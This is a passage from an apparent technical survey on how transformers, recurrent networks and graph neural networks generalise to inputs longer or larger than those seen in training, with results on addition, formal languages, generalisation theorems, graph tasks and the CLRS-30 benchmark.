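Ten runs are too few to show how this variation is distributed. Zhao and colleagues trained far more models, 200 at each of many network sizes, on reversed sums with index hints. They tested each model on 64,000 sums of 40 digits, five more than the training maximum, so the random choice of test sums can change a score by only a fraction of a percentage point. The runs split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, even under a continuous error score.

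The smallest networks produced only the low cluster of scores. The high cluster appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) per layer. After that, the share of successful runs and the average score grew gradually with network size, while the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump too, but the size at which it appears depends partly on the random seeds.

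The split into two clusters affects the usual ways of reporting results. Suppose every successful run scores 95% and every failed run scores 5%.

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Chance that the best of ten scores 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 40% |
| 10% | 14% | 65% |
| 30% | 32% | 97% |
| 80% | 77% | over 99.9% |

No run scores anywhere near 32%, so the averages don't describe any actual model. The best score out of ten runs fairly indicates whether a network of this kind can learn the task at all. It is a poor guide for someone who will train only one model, because a method that fails in seven runs out of ten almost always looks as good by that measure as one that fails in two. Zhao and colleagues avoid both problems by reporting the share of runs that score above a threshold, 20% for addition, and the average score of those runs.

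They also trained networks to count from one number to another. As the networks got wider, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. The average was misleading because the successful runs improved throughout, but there were fewer of them at intermediate widths.

Averaging over seeds can also make sudden drops in accuracy look gradual. If ten runs each fail abruptly, one at 45 digits, the next at 50 and so on up to 90, their average declines in small steps. Plotting each run as its own line makes the sudden drops visible. Plotting only one run can mislead, because it may show a sudden drop at 45 digits that most other runs don't have.

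### Choosing when to stop

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and usually choose the final one or the one that does best on held-out examples of the training lengths. Neither is sure to do well on longer sums. In the runs of Zhou and colleagues, the training loss was close to zero after 10,000 of 50,000 steps, but accuracy on longer sums kept changing. It mostly rose with the FIRE position encoding but went up and down with the others, sometimes rising sharply late in training while accuracy within the training range stayed the same.

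Research on language models suggests that long training can hurt performance on texts longer than those used in training. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, from October 2026, trained transformers on 2,000-token stretches of text and tested how well they could use information in texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Models with weight decay peaked early and then got worse. Without weight decay, the peak came later, after 44,000 steps, and was 55% higher, but the score fell to almost half its peak by the end of training. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training, largely prevented the decline once the researchers moved it to a different place in the network.

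None of this applies directly to addition. Zhou and colleagues found that moderate weight decay slightly improved the odds of a good run, while a dropout rate of 0.2 severely damaged extrapolation. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that longer training was associated with better results on long sums and products, for a type of network that calculates step by step. These studies differ in their tasks, networks and placement of dropout, so it is hard to explain why their results disagree. For a new task, it is safest to measure long-input accuracy throughout training.

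Even with a fixed rule for choosing the checkpoint, results can vary so much between seeds that it is hard to compare two methods. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained networks to keep a running sum modulo 5 (the remainder after dividing by 5) over sequences of up to 40 numbers and tested them at 80, with seven seeds each. Using the checkpoint with the lowest loss at length 40 instead of the final one reversed which of two models had the higher average, which isn't surprising given how much the runs differed. At the final checkpoint, the baseline averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 22.4 points, which leaves an uncertainty of about 8 points in the average. A variant with an extra attention module had nearly the same average, 70.8%, but was more dependable, with a standard deviation of only 8.3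 points.

Choosing the checkpoint that scores highest on the test lengths makes the result look too good, because scores fluctuate between checkpoints and some high scores will be due to luck. Setting aside some lengths for choosing the checkpoint avoids this. For a model trained on up to 40 digits, researchers could choose the checkpoint using 50-digit sums and report results for 60 digits or more. They should then state that they used 50-digit sums to choose the checkpoint, even though the model never trained on them.

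### Help from related tasks

A model may learn to add long numbers without seeing long sums in training if it is trained on a similar task at greater length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on reversed addition of up to 16 digits and on two helper tasks of up to 32 digits, which were adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur. Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, while the best runs with helper tasks could often add numbers about as long as those they could handle in the helper tasks. Subtraction also worked as a helper task.

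The researchers also tried a helper task that only copies the first of the two numbers, in the same layout and at the longer lengths. It made no difference. Copying makes the later positions familiar but gives no practice in pairing up the columns, so familiarity with the positions was not enough on its own to remove the cliff.

The transfer was unreliable. Results differed noticeably across five seeds, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits varied widely during training. Transfer also worked best when the maximum training lengths for the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other, so a helper task with very long inputs won't extend addition learned from short numbers to similar lengths.

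Pretraining on ordinary text seems to help in a similar way. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the language model SmolLM-360M on reversed addition, the later ones extrapolated further. But Barman and colleagues' pretrained models failed within two digits on sums in ordinary notation, so pretraining doesn't remove the need for a suitable format.

### Thousands of digits

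Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, put the best results for transformers at two to seven times the training length, even with all the available formats and encodings. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) is near the top of that range. Its model first trains on correct sums of up to 16 digits, with no special encoding. The model then answers 50,000 sums that are one digit longer, trains on its own answers, and repeats the process one digit at a time until it is nearly perfect at 100 digits. That is 6.25 times the longest sums for which it was given correct answers. By the end, though, it has trained on its own answers to sums almost as long as those in the test, so it extrapolates by only one digit in each round.

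Networks that keep a running state can add much longer numbers. *Rational Transductors* (2026) adds such a state to a transformer to store the carry. After training on 10 to 40 digits, the resulting model scored 100% at every tested length up to 1,000. An ordinary transformer in the same experiment scored 0% at 100 digits. However, it used learned absolute positions, which work poorly on longer inputs, so the gap would be smaller against the best transformers.

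As of late 2026, the longest extrapolation is by Papazov and colleagues, whose network trained on numbers of at most 3 digits and added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest they tested. The network, which is not a transformer, reads one cell of a grid at a time, and at each step it writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell, like a person working on squared paper. The numbers stay on the grid, so a longer sum takes more steps but doesn't require the network to handle new positions or distances. Training shows it every move of a correct program, which is far more help than a list of sums and answers. For decimal addition, 250 such demonstrations were enough, though success depended on the learning-rate schedule and more training did not always help.

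Papazov and colleagues also used a stricter test than most. They required every step to be right on ten random sums and on every pair of numbers that repeat a single digit, because random sums rarely contain long carries. A carry passes through any column whose digits add up to 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. A run of six such columns should occur in fewer than one in 10,000 random 100-digit sums, so a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, could add random binary numbers 100 times longer than those it was trained on, but it failed on long carries in later tests. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of nines takes about 50 million steps, and several of Papazov and colleagues' networks did it without a mistake.

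Even this leaves almost all 5,000-digit sums untested. For binary addition, the researchers constructed a rule that matches every demonstration of up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer numbers. A similar rule could fail only after 5,000 digits. They therefore extracted explicit rules from some of the trained networks and proved that these rules add correctly at every length. The proof covers a network only if its internal states never drift from the extracted rules, which the researchers could check on examples but not prove.

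## Formal tasks, and what theorems promise about longer inputs

The proof by Papazov and colleagues covers particular networks that add. Other researchers have tried to work out more generally which tasks a transformer can still do on inputs longer than those it was trained on. They mostly use formal tasks, which are questions about strings of symbols with an exactly defined answer at every length. In *majority*, the model must decide whether at least half of the bits in a string of 0s and 1s are 1, and in *parity*, whether the number of 1s is odd. The string 11101100 has five 1s out of eight, so both answers are yes. Flipping any one bit changes the parity answer but not the majority answer.

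Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, used such tasks to compare seven theories of what transformers can do. They trained small transformers on 8,192 examples in all, of sizes 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32. They then tested them at 19 sizes up to 256, eight times the largest training size, with 1,024 fresh examples at each size. Each task took 135 runs, covering every combination of three network sizes, nine positional encodings and five seeds.

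Altabaa and colleagues also kept the balance of answers steady as the strings grew. In one task, the model must decide whether all the bits are 1. With fair coin flips, a string of 32 bits would be all 1s about once in four billion times, so a model that always answered no would score almost perfectly. They therefore made 1s more common in longer strings (97.9% of bits at size 32, 99.7% at size 256), so that yes and no stayed equally likely.

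### Accuracy above chance, at every size

For majority, they left the bits as fair coin flips. Ties count as yes, and ties are more common in short strings, so a model that ignores its input and always answers yes scores 64% at 8 bits and 52% at 256. Plotted against size, that looks like a drop-off. To remove this effect, Altabaa and colleagues report *normalised accuracy*,

(a − b) / (1 − b),

where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer at that size. The model that always answers yes now scores 0 everywhere. A model that is right 76% of the time scores (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 50% at 256 bits but only (0.76 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 33% at 8 bits. For addition and bracket matching, whose answers are whole sequences, they report plain accuracy, because models that fail these tasks generally score near 0 anyway.

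A model passes up to size n if its normalised accuracy reaches 90% at every size tested up to n, including the five training sizes. A model that passes from 48 to 112, fails at 128 and passes again at 144 gets credit only up to 112. This rule is strict for a single model because the measured score varies from one set of 1,024 examples to the next. On a balanced yes-or-no task, 90% normalised accuracy means 95% correct, and a model whose true accuracy is 96% has only about a 40% chance of passing at all 19 sizes.

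The rule for tasks is lenient, because a task passes if any one of the 135 runs does. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 74% of the time. The rule suits a test of theories that are mostly about whether a suitable transformer exists. But like the best-of-ten scores for addition, it doesn't show how reliably runs succeed.

### A language that can only count

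The theory that did best is based on C-RASP, a counting variant of the RASP language. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there, combine yes-or-no answers, count the positions so far at which some condition holds, and add, subtract or compare counts. Information travels between positions only through these counts. A program for majority counts the 1s and the 0s and compares them. A program for brackets of one kind checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. An attention head that gives every position so far the same weight can supply each count as a proportion, so a transformer can carry out any C-RASP program.

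*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that no C-RASP program computes parity. C-RASP programs can compare two counts to find which is larger, but the comparison doesn't show whether either count is odd.

Altabaa and colleagues classify a task as easy under this theory if a C-RASP program solves it at every input length, and as hard otherwise. A few of the "hard" classifications depend on standard conjectures.

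| Task | Under C-RASP | Did any run pass up to size 256? |
|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1, or is any bit 1? | Easy | Yes |
| Majority | Easy | Yes |
| The same all/any question about two fixed bits | Easy | Yes |
| Parity of two fixed bits | Easy | Yes |
| Brackets of one kind, any depth | Easy | Yes |
| Brackets of one kind, at most 4 deep | Easy | No |
| Brackets of two kinds, at most 4 deep | Easy | No |
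| Brackets of two kinds, any depth | Hard | No |
| One-hop induction | Hard | Yes |
| Two-hop and three-hop induction (two tasks) | Hard | No |
| Parity | Hard | No |
| Binary addition | Hard | No |
| Does a graph contain a given edge? | Hard | No |
| Does a path join two nodes, with or without regard to edge direction? (two tasks) | Hard | No |

In the bracket tasks, after each bracket the model has to list the symbols that could legally come next. In one-hop induction, it finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and gives the symbol that followed it, so the answer for b d a c b d a is c. Each further hop repeats the search from the symbol just found.

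The results on the two tasks with fixed bits are less impressive than they seem. The bits that matter are always in the same places among the first 20, so making the string eight times longer only adds bits to ignore.

### How well the theories did

C-RASP matches 13 of the 16 outcomes. It is wrong on one-hop induction and the two bracket tasks with limited depth. One-hop induction needs attention to pick out a position by its content instead of averaging over all positions. A theory called Star-free matches 10 outcomes, and four others match 8 each. Another, based on how often flipping a bit changes the answer, applies to only six of the tasks and matches five.

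Models failed on ten of the 16 tasks, so predicting that every task is hard would also score 10. TC⁰ and MPC, two of the theories that scored 8, predict that all tasks except the two path tasks are easy, because they set only a loose upper limit on what a transformer can compute. The other two that scored 8, AC⁰ and BAPO, limit how much attention can gather from the input, and they wrongly predict that majority is hard.

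The scores also depend on very few runs. Only one of 135 runs passed the task with brackets of one kind at any depth, and it used a medium-sized network without positional encoding. If that run had failed, C-RASP would have scored 12 and Star-free 11. The result for one-hop induction is somewhat more secure, because at least one seed passed in 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and encoding.

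In a second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained one type of transformer separately at each size up to 256, with up to 65,536 examples, and tested it at that same size. Eight of the ten tasks that had failed at size 256 failed there again, so the gap between training and test sizes can't be the whole explanation. Parity and the two path tasks failed even at size 8. The transformer learned the two bracket tasks with limited depth at every size when it trained at that size, but no run trained on sizes up to 32 passed them at 256. These two tasks show the clearest failures of size generalisation in the study, although the second experiment used only one transformer design.

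The format of the addition task also matters when interpreting its result. The graded version presents the two binary numbers one after the other and requires the model to output the leading digit of the sum first, without the index hints or reversed digits that helped Zhou and colleagues reach 100 digits.

Altabaa and colleagues also gave most of the tasks to five pretrained language models, at sizes up to 128. With reasoning turned off, the models passed only the all/any task and the search for a given edge. None passed majority, which small transformers had learned from 8,192 examples. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128. The problem sizes in these models' training data are unknown, so the scores aren't evidence of extrapolation.

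### When short strings settle a rule

As the quus example showed, passing at every size up to 256 does not in general imply anything about size 257. But it can if the possible rules are limited in advance.

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol together determine the next state, and the state at the end determines the answer. Suppose an unknown rule on bits comes from an automaton with at most two states. There are only 26 such rules, and the answers to the seven strings of length 0, 1 and 2 always identify the right one. Take these answers:

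| String | Answer |
|---|---|
| (empty) | no |
| 0 | no |
| 1 | yes |
| 10 | yes |
| 11 | no |

The answer changes after a 1, so a 1 moves the machine from its starting state to the other state, while a 0 leaves it where it was. From the other state, a 0 keeps it there (10 gives yes) and a 1 sends it back (11 gives no). These moves fully define the machine, so its rule, parity, holds for a string of a million bits as surely as for these short ones.

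The conclusion depends on limiting the automaton to two states. A three-state automaton can check whether the number of 1s leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. It gives the same answers as parity on all seven strings of up to two symbols and first differs on 111. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) prove that strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify any rule that an automaton with c states can compute, which means 4 symbols for three states and 18 for ten. But the learner needs the answer for every string up to that length, and there are 524,287 binary strings of up to 18 symbols.

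### A guarantee without a number

Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers with learned absolute position encodings or none. Their idealised learner is given the right answer to every input of up to n/2 symbols. It picks a transformer that can read n symbols and gives all these answers. The choice must be close to the simplest such transformer, by a score that combines the number of layers, the size of the weights, the numerical precision and other factors. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols. The theorem also covers an extended C-RASP whose programs can look a fixed distance back.

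The proof works much like the automaton example. A limit on complexity leaves only finitely many distinct algorithms, and each incorrect one gives a wrong answer at some input length. Once the training strings are long enough to expose all of these errors, only correct algorithms remain. But the theorem gives no value for N₀, so the required training length could be 50 symbols or 50 million.

Huang and colleagues also proved that their theorem does not cover adding n-digit numbers in ordinary notation or copying arbitrary strings. For these tasks, the learner's networks have to become more complex as n grows. The result doesn't rule out success at particular lengths.

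Experiments tested the theory by training networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols, choosing the training settings by performance up to length 100, and measuring generalisation on lengths 101 to 150. Of 17 rules that automata can check, the networks generalised on all 13 that have an extended C-RASP program and failed on the other four. The theory predicted this outcome even though the networks had seen only samples of the possible strings and ordinary training does not minimise the complexity score. However, the longest test inputs were only three times as long as the longest training inputs, and a theorem about all sufficiently large n guarantees nothing about that range in particular.

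### Whether anyone can compute how long is enough

Chen and colleagues studied how long training strings must be for a learner to generalize to longer inputs. Their learner tries the possible rules from simplest to most complex and returns the first that fits every training string. They prove that no other learner can succeed with shorter strings in the worst case. The method would be far too slow in practice, but it shows what the data can determine given unlimited computation.

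For a simple class of one-layer C-RASP programs, they show that the required length grows at most with the square of T, the largest whole number in the program. These programs compare the number of 1s with a fixed share of the length, as majority does. The required length depends on T because larger whole numbers allow shares that are closer together. For example, "more than half of the bits are 1" and "more than 51/101 of the bits are 1" give the same answer on every string of up to 100 bits. They first differ at 101 bits, on strings with 51 ones. Even at 256 bits, they disagree on only about one random string in twenty, so a model that has learned the wrong rule could come close to the 90% pass mark at that size.

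For some classes, a sufficient length exists for every level of complexity, but no algorithm can calculate it. Chen and colleagues show this for context-free grammars, which define nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length, we could decide whether two grammars describe the same strings by comparing them on every string up to that length. But no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of grammars.

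Yang and colleagues proved that the same is true of C-RASP once programs have two layers of counting. Given an equation in whole numbers, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution. No algorithm can tell in general whether such an equation has a solution, so no algorithm can tell whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings. Chen and colleagues had found a bound for some two-layer programs, but those programs have no constant terms, such as the 4 in "at most 4 deep".

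The result also holds for transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If they round inside attention too, as real hardware does, Yang and colleagues show that a sufficient length can be computed and grows exponentially with the size of the network. No better bound is possible in the worst case. For example, the rule "the string contains at least 2²⁰ a's" has a short description, since 2²⁰ takes 21 binary digits to write, but on strings shorter than about a million symbols it gives the same answers as a rule that rejects every string.

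These results describe the worst case over all rules up to a given size. They imply that no general procedure can take the size of a two-layer C-RASP program, or of a matching transformer, and compute a training length that is always sufficient. They don't show that majority in particular needs long strings. Yang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly. Ordinary training meets neither assumption, which can only weaken a guarantee.

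### A few long strings or many short ones

Training on every string is impractical even at modest lengths, since there are over four billion strings of 32 bits. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study what training on a random sample can guarantee. They consider transformers that round all their numbers and have no positional encoding. Such a network behaves like an automaton that can move forward through a series of stages but never return to one it has left. Training strings can show what happens in the last stages only if they are long enough to reach them.

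In one of their test tasks, the model must decide whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. A random string of 15 letters has about a 1 in 335,000 chance of containing them all, so the answer is no for nearly every short example. A random string of 60 letters contains them all 78% of the time.

Their theorem bounds the error at all longer lengths by a quantity proportional to 1/(N·a), where N is the number of training strings and a is a lower bound on the chance that a string of up to K symbols gets through all the stages. If there are at most C stages and the alphabet has s symbols, a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success. For s = 2 and C = 10, the table shows how many training strings are needed, as a multiple of the number that would be enough if every string went through all the stages.

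| Maximum training length K | a | Relative number of strings | Strings × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | over 0.999 | 1.0 | 40 |

The theorem guarantees nothing for strings shorter than 10 symbols, however many there are. Just above that length, making the strings two symbols longer reduces the data needed by far more than it adds. From about 25 symbols on, extra length helps little, and adding more strings is more useful.

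The theorem assumes uniformly random strings, a rule that some small transformer computes exactly, and a learner that fits all the training data. Henry and colleagues analyse two such learners. One returns any network that fits the data. The other tries random weights until it finds a fit, which roughly imitates ordinary training's bias toward solutions that occupy a large part of the parameter space. The theorem doesn't give usable training lengths, because C depends on how many distinct values the network can represent, which is enormous at normal precision.

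Henry and colleagues then trained networks in the usual way on three families of tasks, with ten seeds, and tested them at five times the training length. When the training strings were longer, the networks needed far fewer of them, which is broadly consistent with the theory. But the experiment included only runs that got every training answer right, so its results don't cover runs that never fit their data. Zhou and colleagues' models also extrapolated further when trained on fewer but longer sums, although this theorem doesn't cover addition or the positional encodings those models used.

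### What training finds instead

Parity shows how far a trained network can be from these idealised learners. A learner that considers only two-state automata can identify parity from seven strings. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on 65,536 examples of 8 bits, which almost certainly included each of the 256 possible strings many times. The five runs still got only 50% to 59% of their training examples right. Some transformers can compute parity, so they attribute the failure to the training process. They think the best explanation is the theory based on flipping bits, which holds that when almost every bit can change the answer, good settings of the weights are isolated points that training is unlikely to find.

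Altabaa and colleagues' results on finding an edge in a graph support the same conclusion. No run passed when the training data gave only the final answer. After they put the query before the list of edges and labelled every edge as a match or not, one type of network passed at sizes up to 256.

A trained transformer can also fit its data without finding one rule for all lengths. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained transformers and recurrent networks to add numbers modulo m, which for m = 2 is parity. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates its internal state by the same rule each time, as an automaton does. Training at one length helped the recurrent networks at other lengths. It gave the transformers little or no benefit at other lengths and sometimes made them worse, which suggests that they had learned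 a separate solution for each length. The models that shared more of what they learned between lengths also tended to generalise better to longer inputs. Researchers can measure this sharing using only lengths within the training range.

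## Graph networks on larger graphs

A larger graph has more nodes, and the connections around individual nodes can also differ. A map of a bigger region has more junctions, but most still join three or four roads. In a bigger social network, the best-connected people usually have more contacts too. Yehudai and colleagues showed that changes in these local connections can make a graph neural network fail on larger graphs, even when it only has to count edges.

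### Counting edges with the wrong weights

Take a graph network of the kind described earlier, with a single layer, no nonlinear function and an added constant, and let every node start with the value 1. In the final sum, each of the n nodes contributes an amount c from its own value and the constant. Each of the m edges makes two nodes neighbours of each other, so it contributes the neighbour weight w twice. The prediction is therefore

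c·n + 2w·m,

which equals the number of edges in any graph if c = 0 and w = 0.5.

Now suppose every training graph has 10 nodes and 20 edges. The weights c = 1 and w = 0.25 also fit perfectly, which leaves no error for training to correct.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Prediction with c = 1, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Larger, two edges per node | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Larger, four edges per node | 100 | 400 | 300 |

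The wrong weights still work on a graph ten times as large if it has two edges per node, as the training graphs do, but they fail when that ratio changes.

In an appendix, Yehudai and colleagues prove that this is the normal outcome of training such a network. When all training graphs have the same ratio of nodes to edges, infinitely many choices of weights fit them. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the fit closest to its random starting point, which has zero probability of being the correct one. Adding graphs of other sizes doesn't help if they have the same ratio, but adding a single graph with a different ratio does, because only c = 0 and w = 0.5 fit both ratios.

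A penalty on large weights doesn't reliably help either. In the example, the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights has c ≈ 0.22 and w ≈ 0.44, and predicts 378 edges for the last graph. Penalising the weights' absolute values instead would select the correct weights here, but not on graphs with fewer than half as many edges as nodes.

### When the neighbourhoods change

For deeper networks, Yehudai and colleagues use *d-patterns* to describe a node's surroundings. The 0-pattern of a node is its own label. The 1-pattern adds how many neighbours it has with each label, so if all nodes have the same label, it is the node's *degree*, its number of neighbours. The 2-pattern adds the 1-patterns of the neighbours, and so on.

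A network with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern, because it receives no information that distinguishes them. Conversely, for any finite list of d-patterns and any choice of output for each, some network with d + 2 layers produces those outputs. A network's outputs on small graphs therefore don't determine its outputs on patterns that occur only in large ones. If every large graph has at least one node with a new pattern, then for any task that a graph network can solve at every size, some choice of weights solves it perfectly on the small graphs and gives arbitrarily wrong answers on all the large ones. This resembles the quus example, with unfamiliar neighbourhoods in place of large numbers.

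The theorem shows that bad weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Yehudai and colleagues generated random graphs by joining each pair of nodes with probability p, which gives an average degree of about np for a graph of n nodes. They labelled each graph with the output of a second network with fixed random weights, so a perfect solution for all sizes existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and p = 0.3, so their average degrees were about 12 to 15. Over ten seeds, the error on new graphs of those sizes was practically zero.

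The error grew steadily as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes with p still at 0.3, which gives an average degree of about 45 at that size. It stayed much lower when the researchers reduced p to keep the average degree constant. When they fixed the size at 100 nodes and varied p from 0.05 to 0.5, the error was smallest at p = 0.15, which gives the same average degree as in training, 15. Networks with more layers generalised worse, as the theory suggests, because they respond to more detailed patterns, and more of those did not appear in training.

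A plot of error against the number of nodes can't separate these effects. Anyone who can generate test graphs should make two series of increasing size, one in which the degree grows as it would in practice and one in which it stays at its training value. If error rises only in the first series, the cause is the change in neighbourhoods.

### Splitting real data by size

Researchers usually can't choose the sizes of real graphs. Yehudai and colleagues trained models to classify graphs in seven collections of molecules, proteins and social networks, each with two classes. They trained on the smallest 50% of graphs in each collection and tested on the largest 10%. In five of the seven collections, accuracy was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on the large graphs than on held-out small ones.

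The other two collections, PROTEINS and DD, seem to show no loss of accuracy. But *SizeShiftReg* (Buffelli, Liò and Vandin, 2022) gives statistics showing that the class balance also changes with size. The table compares the accuracies from the first paper with the score from always predicting the more common class at that size.

| Collection | Small graphs: network | Small graphs: best constant answer | Large graphs: network | Large graphs: best constant answer |
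|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 75.5% | 62.3% | 65.9% | 80.8% |
| NCI109 | 78.4% | 62.0% | 68.9% | 78.6% |
| PROTEINS | 75.4% | 58.0% | 76.0% | 90.2% |
| DD | 71.1% | 64.5% | 76.3% | 79.7% |

The network always beats the constant answer on small graphs but always loses to it on large ones. So although its score on PROTEINS stays at 75% to 76%, its performance relative to the constant answer drops substantially. Part of the problem is that, in all four collections, the common class among small graphs is the rare one among large graphs. A network that has learned how common each class is will therefore be biased toward the wrong class on large graphs, even if it handles their structure well.

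Buffelli and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing or always giving the same answer. On the same split, with test graphs three to nine times as large as the training graphs on average, three standard networks scored between 0.15 and 0.25, only somewhat better than guessing. The WL kernel, an older method that compares graphs by their local patterns, scored 0.39 on NCI1 after training on the same small graphs, so better predictions on those large molecules were possible. However, it scored 0 on PROTEINS and DD.

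As a remedy, they make a smaller copy of each training graph by merging nodes until 80% or 90% as many remain, and penalise the network if its node vectors are distributed differently in the copy. Averaged over 50 runs, this raised the scores in every case, to between 0.19 and 0.36. The relative gains are large, 21% to 30% on average, but the original scores were low. The test sets are also small. PROTEINS has 112 large graphs, and only 11 of them belong to the rarer class.

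Comparing d-patterns doesn't predict the losses well. Small and large graphs in the three social collections had almost no patterns in common, and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points. In NCI1 the patterns overlapped heavily, yet accuracy still fell by almost 10 points. The choice of network also matters. On the social collection Deezer, Yehudai and colleagues measured 41% accuracy on large graphs, worse than random guessing, while the three networks of Buffelli and colleagues had correlations of 0.49 to 0.59 without any remedy.

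### Tasks that survive the change

Some tasks depend only on a node's surroundings. Besides counting triangles, the networks in *GraphUniverse* had to assign each node to its community, a group of nodes with similar features and connections. Their performance on this task fell by only about 2% on the larger graphs. The graph generator sets the average degree independently of the number of nodes, so a node has much the same neighbourhood in a large graph as in a small one.

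In triangle counting, by contrast, the standard message-passing network GIN failed on the larger graphs. Networks like GIN can't in general detect whether a node belongs to a triangle, so GIN probably estimated the count from a property that correlated with it in small graphs, such as node degrees. That correlation may not hold when the readout sums over several times as many nodes. Two other networks kept their performance, though one of them, NSD, ran out of memory on the largest graphs.

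A similar contrast appears in work by Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*. One of their tasks is to add edges to a graph so that an attacker who removes well-chosen nodes needs longer to break it apart. They trained on graphs of 20 nodes and scored the increase in the share of nodes that the attacker must remove. A greedy method gives a comparison on random graphs with p = 0.2:

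| Nodes | Edges to add | Gain, trained network | Gain, greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.600 | 0.463 |
| 30 | 22 | 0.650 | 0.579 |
| 40 | 39 | 0.368 | 0.522 |
| 50 | 62 | 0.287 | 0.476 |

The network outperforms the greedy method on graphs of 20 and 30 nodes but does worse at 40 and 50. The greedy method's gains show that the larger graphs still had plenty of room for improvement. The average degree in these graphs grows from about 4 to about 10. On another family of graphs, whose average degree stays near 4, the network's gain rose with size and stayed far above the greedy method's. This fits the idea that rising degree hurts the network, but the two families also differ in other ways, and both require adding many more edges as the graphs grow.

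The same framework did very well on *minimum vertex cover*, the problem of finding the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that touches every edge. After training on 16-node graphs, it produced covers that weighed 93.9% as much as those of a standard approximation algorithm at 16 nodes and 94.5% as much at 1,024 nodes, an extrapolation factor of 64. The software prevents a node from being chosen twice and continues until every edge is covered, so a poor choice only makes the cover somewhat heavier. Because the approximation algorithm is itself imperfect, the comparison doesn't show how far either solution is from the optimum.

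### Networks that execute algorithms

In *neural algorithmic reasoning*, researchers train a network to imitate a known algorithm step by step. Because the algorithm works on inputs of any size, a network that has learned its steps should too. The usual test is CLRS-30, which Veličković and colleagues released in 2022. It contains 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and represents every problem as a graph, even sorting and text search, where each number or character is a node.

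The training instances have up to 16 nodes and the test instances have 64, an extrapolation factor of 4. During training, the network can also learn from *hints*, the intermediate states of the algorithm. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node, the main hint is the set of nodes reached so far. The standard score is the share of output labels that are correct.

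*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports the highest average to date. Its network keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes. To update the vector for (i, k), it combines the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k) for every third node j, much like finding a route from i to k through j. The comparison networks are Triplet-GMPNN (2022) and G-ForgetNet (2024).

| Algorithm, at 64 nodes | Triplet-GMPNN | G-ForgetNet | FloydNet, fixed training set | FloydNet, unlimited training data |
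|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 48.5% | 56.3% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| KMP (finding a word in a text) | 19.5% | 12.5% | 27.4% | 99.4% |
| Quickselect (finding a value of a given rank) | 0.5% | 6.3% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 80.0% | 82.9% | 90.1% | 96.6% |

In the KMP row, FloydNet trained on the fixed set scored 100% on held-out instances of the training sizes and 27.4% at 64 nodes. Training on an unlimited supply of new instances, none larger than before, raised the score at 64 nodes to 99.4%. A lower score above the largest training size can therefore come from too little variety within the training range, as it did with the edge-counting network. The last column also isn't a fair comparison with the older networks, since FloydNet's advantage there comes partly from the data.

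FloydNet usually did better without hints. On binary search, it scored 94.5% without them and 24.7% with them. But on depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before backing up, it scored 75.1% without hints and 100% with them. Predicting hints uses a lot of memory, so the versions with hints had only 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hints. The 96.6% average uses the better version for nearly every algorithm; the versions without hints average 94.8%.

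### One wrong node

These percentages are for single labels, but a user normally needs every label in a graph to be right. If 99% of nodes are right and errors are independent, the share of n-node graphs that are entirely right is 0.99ⁿ, which is 85% at 16 nodes and 53% at 64.

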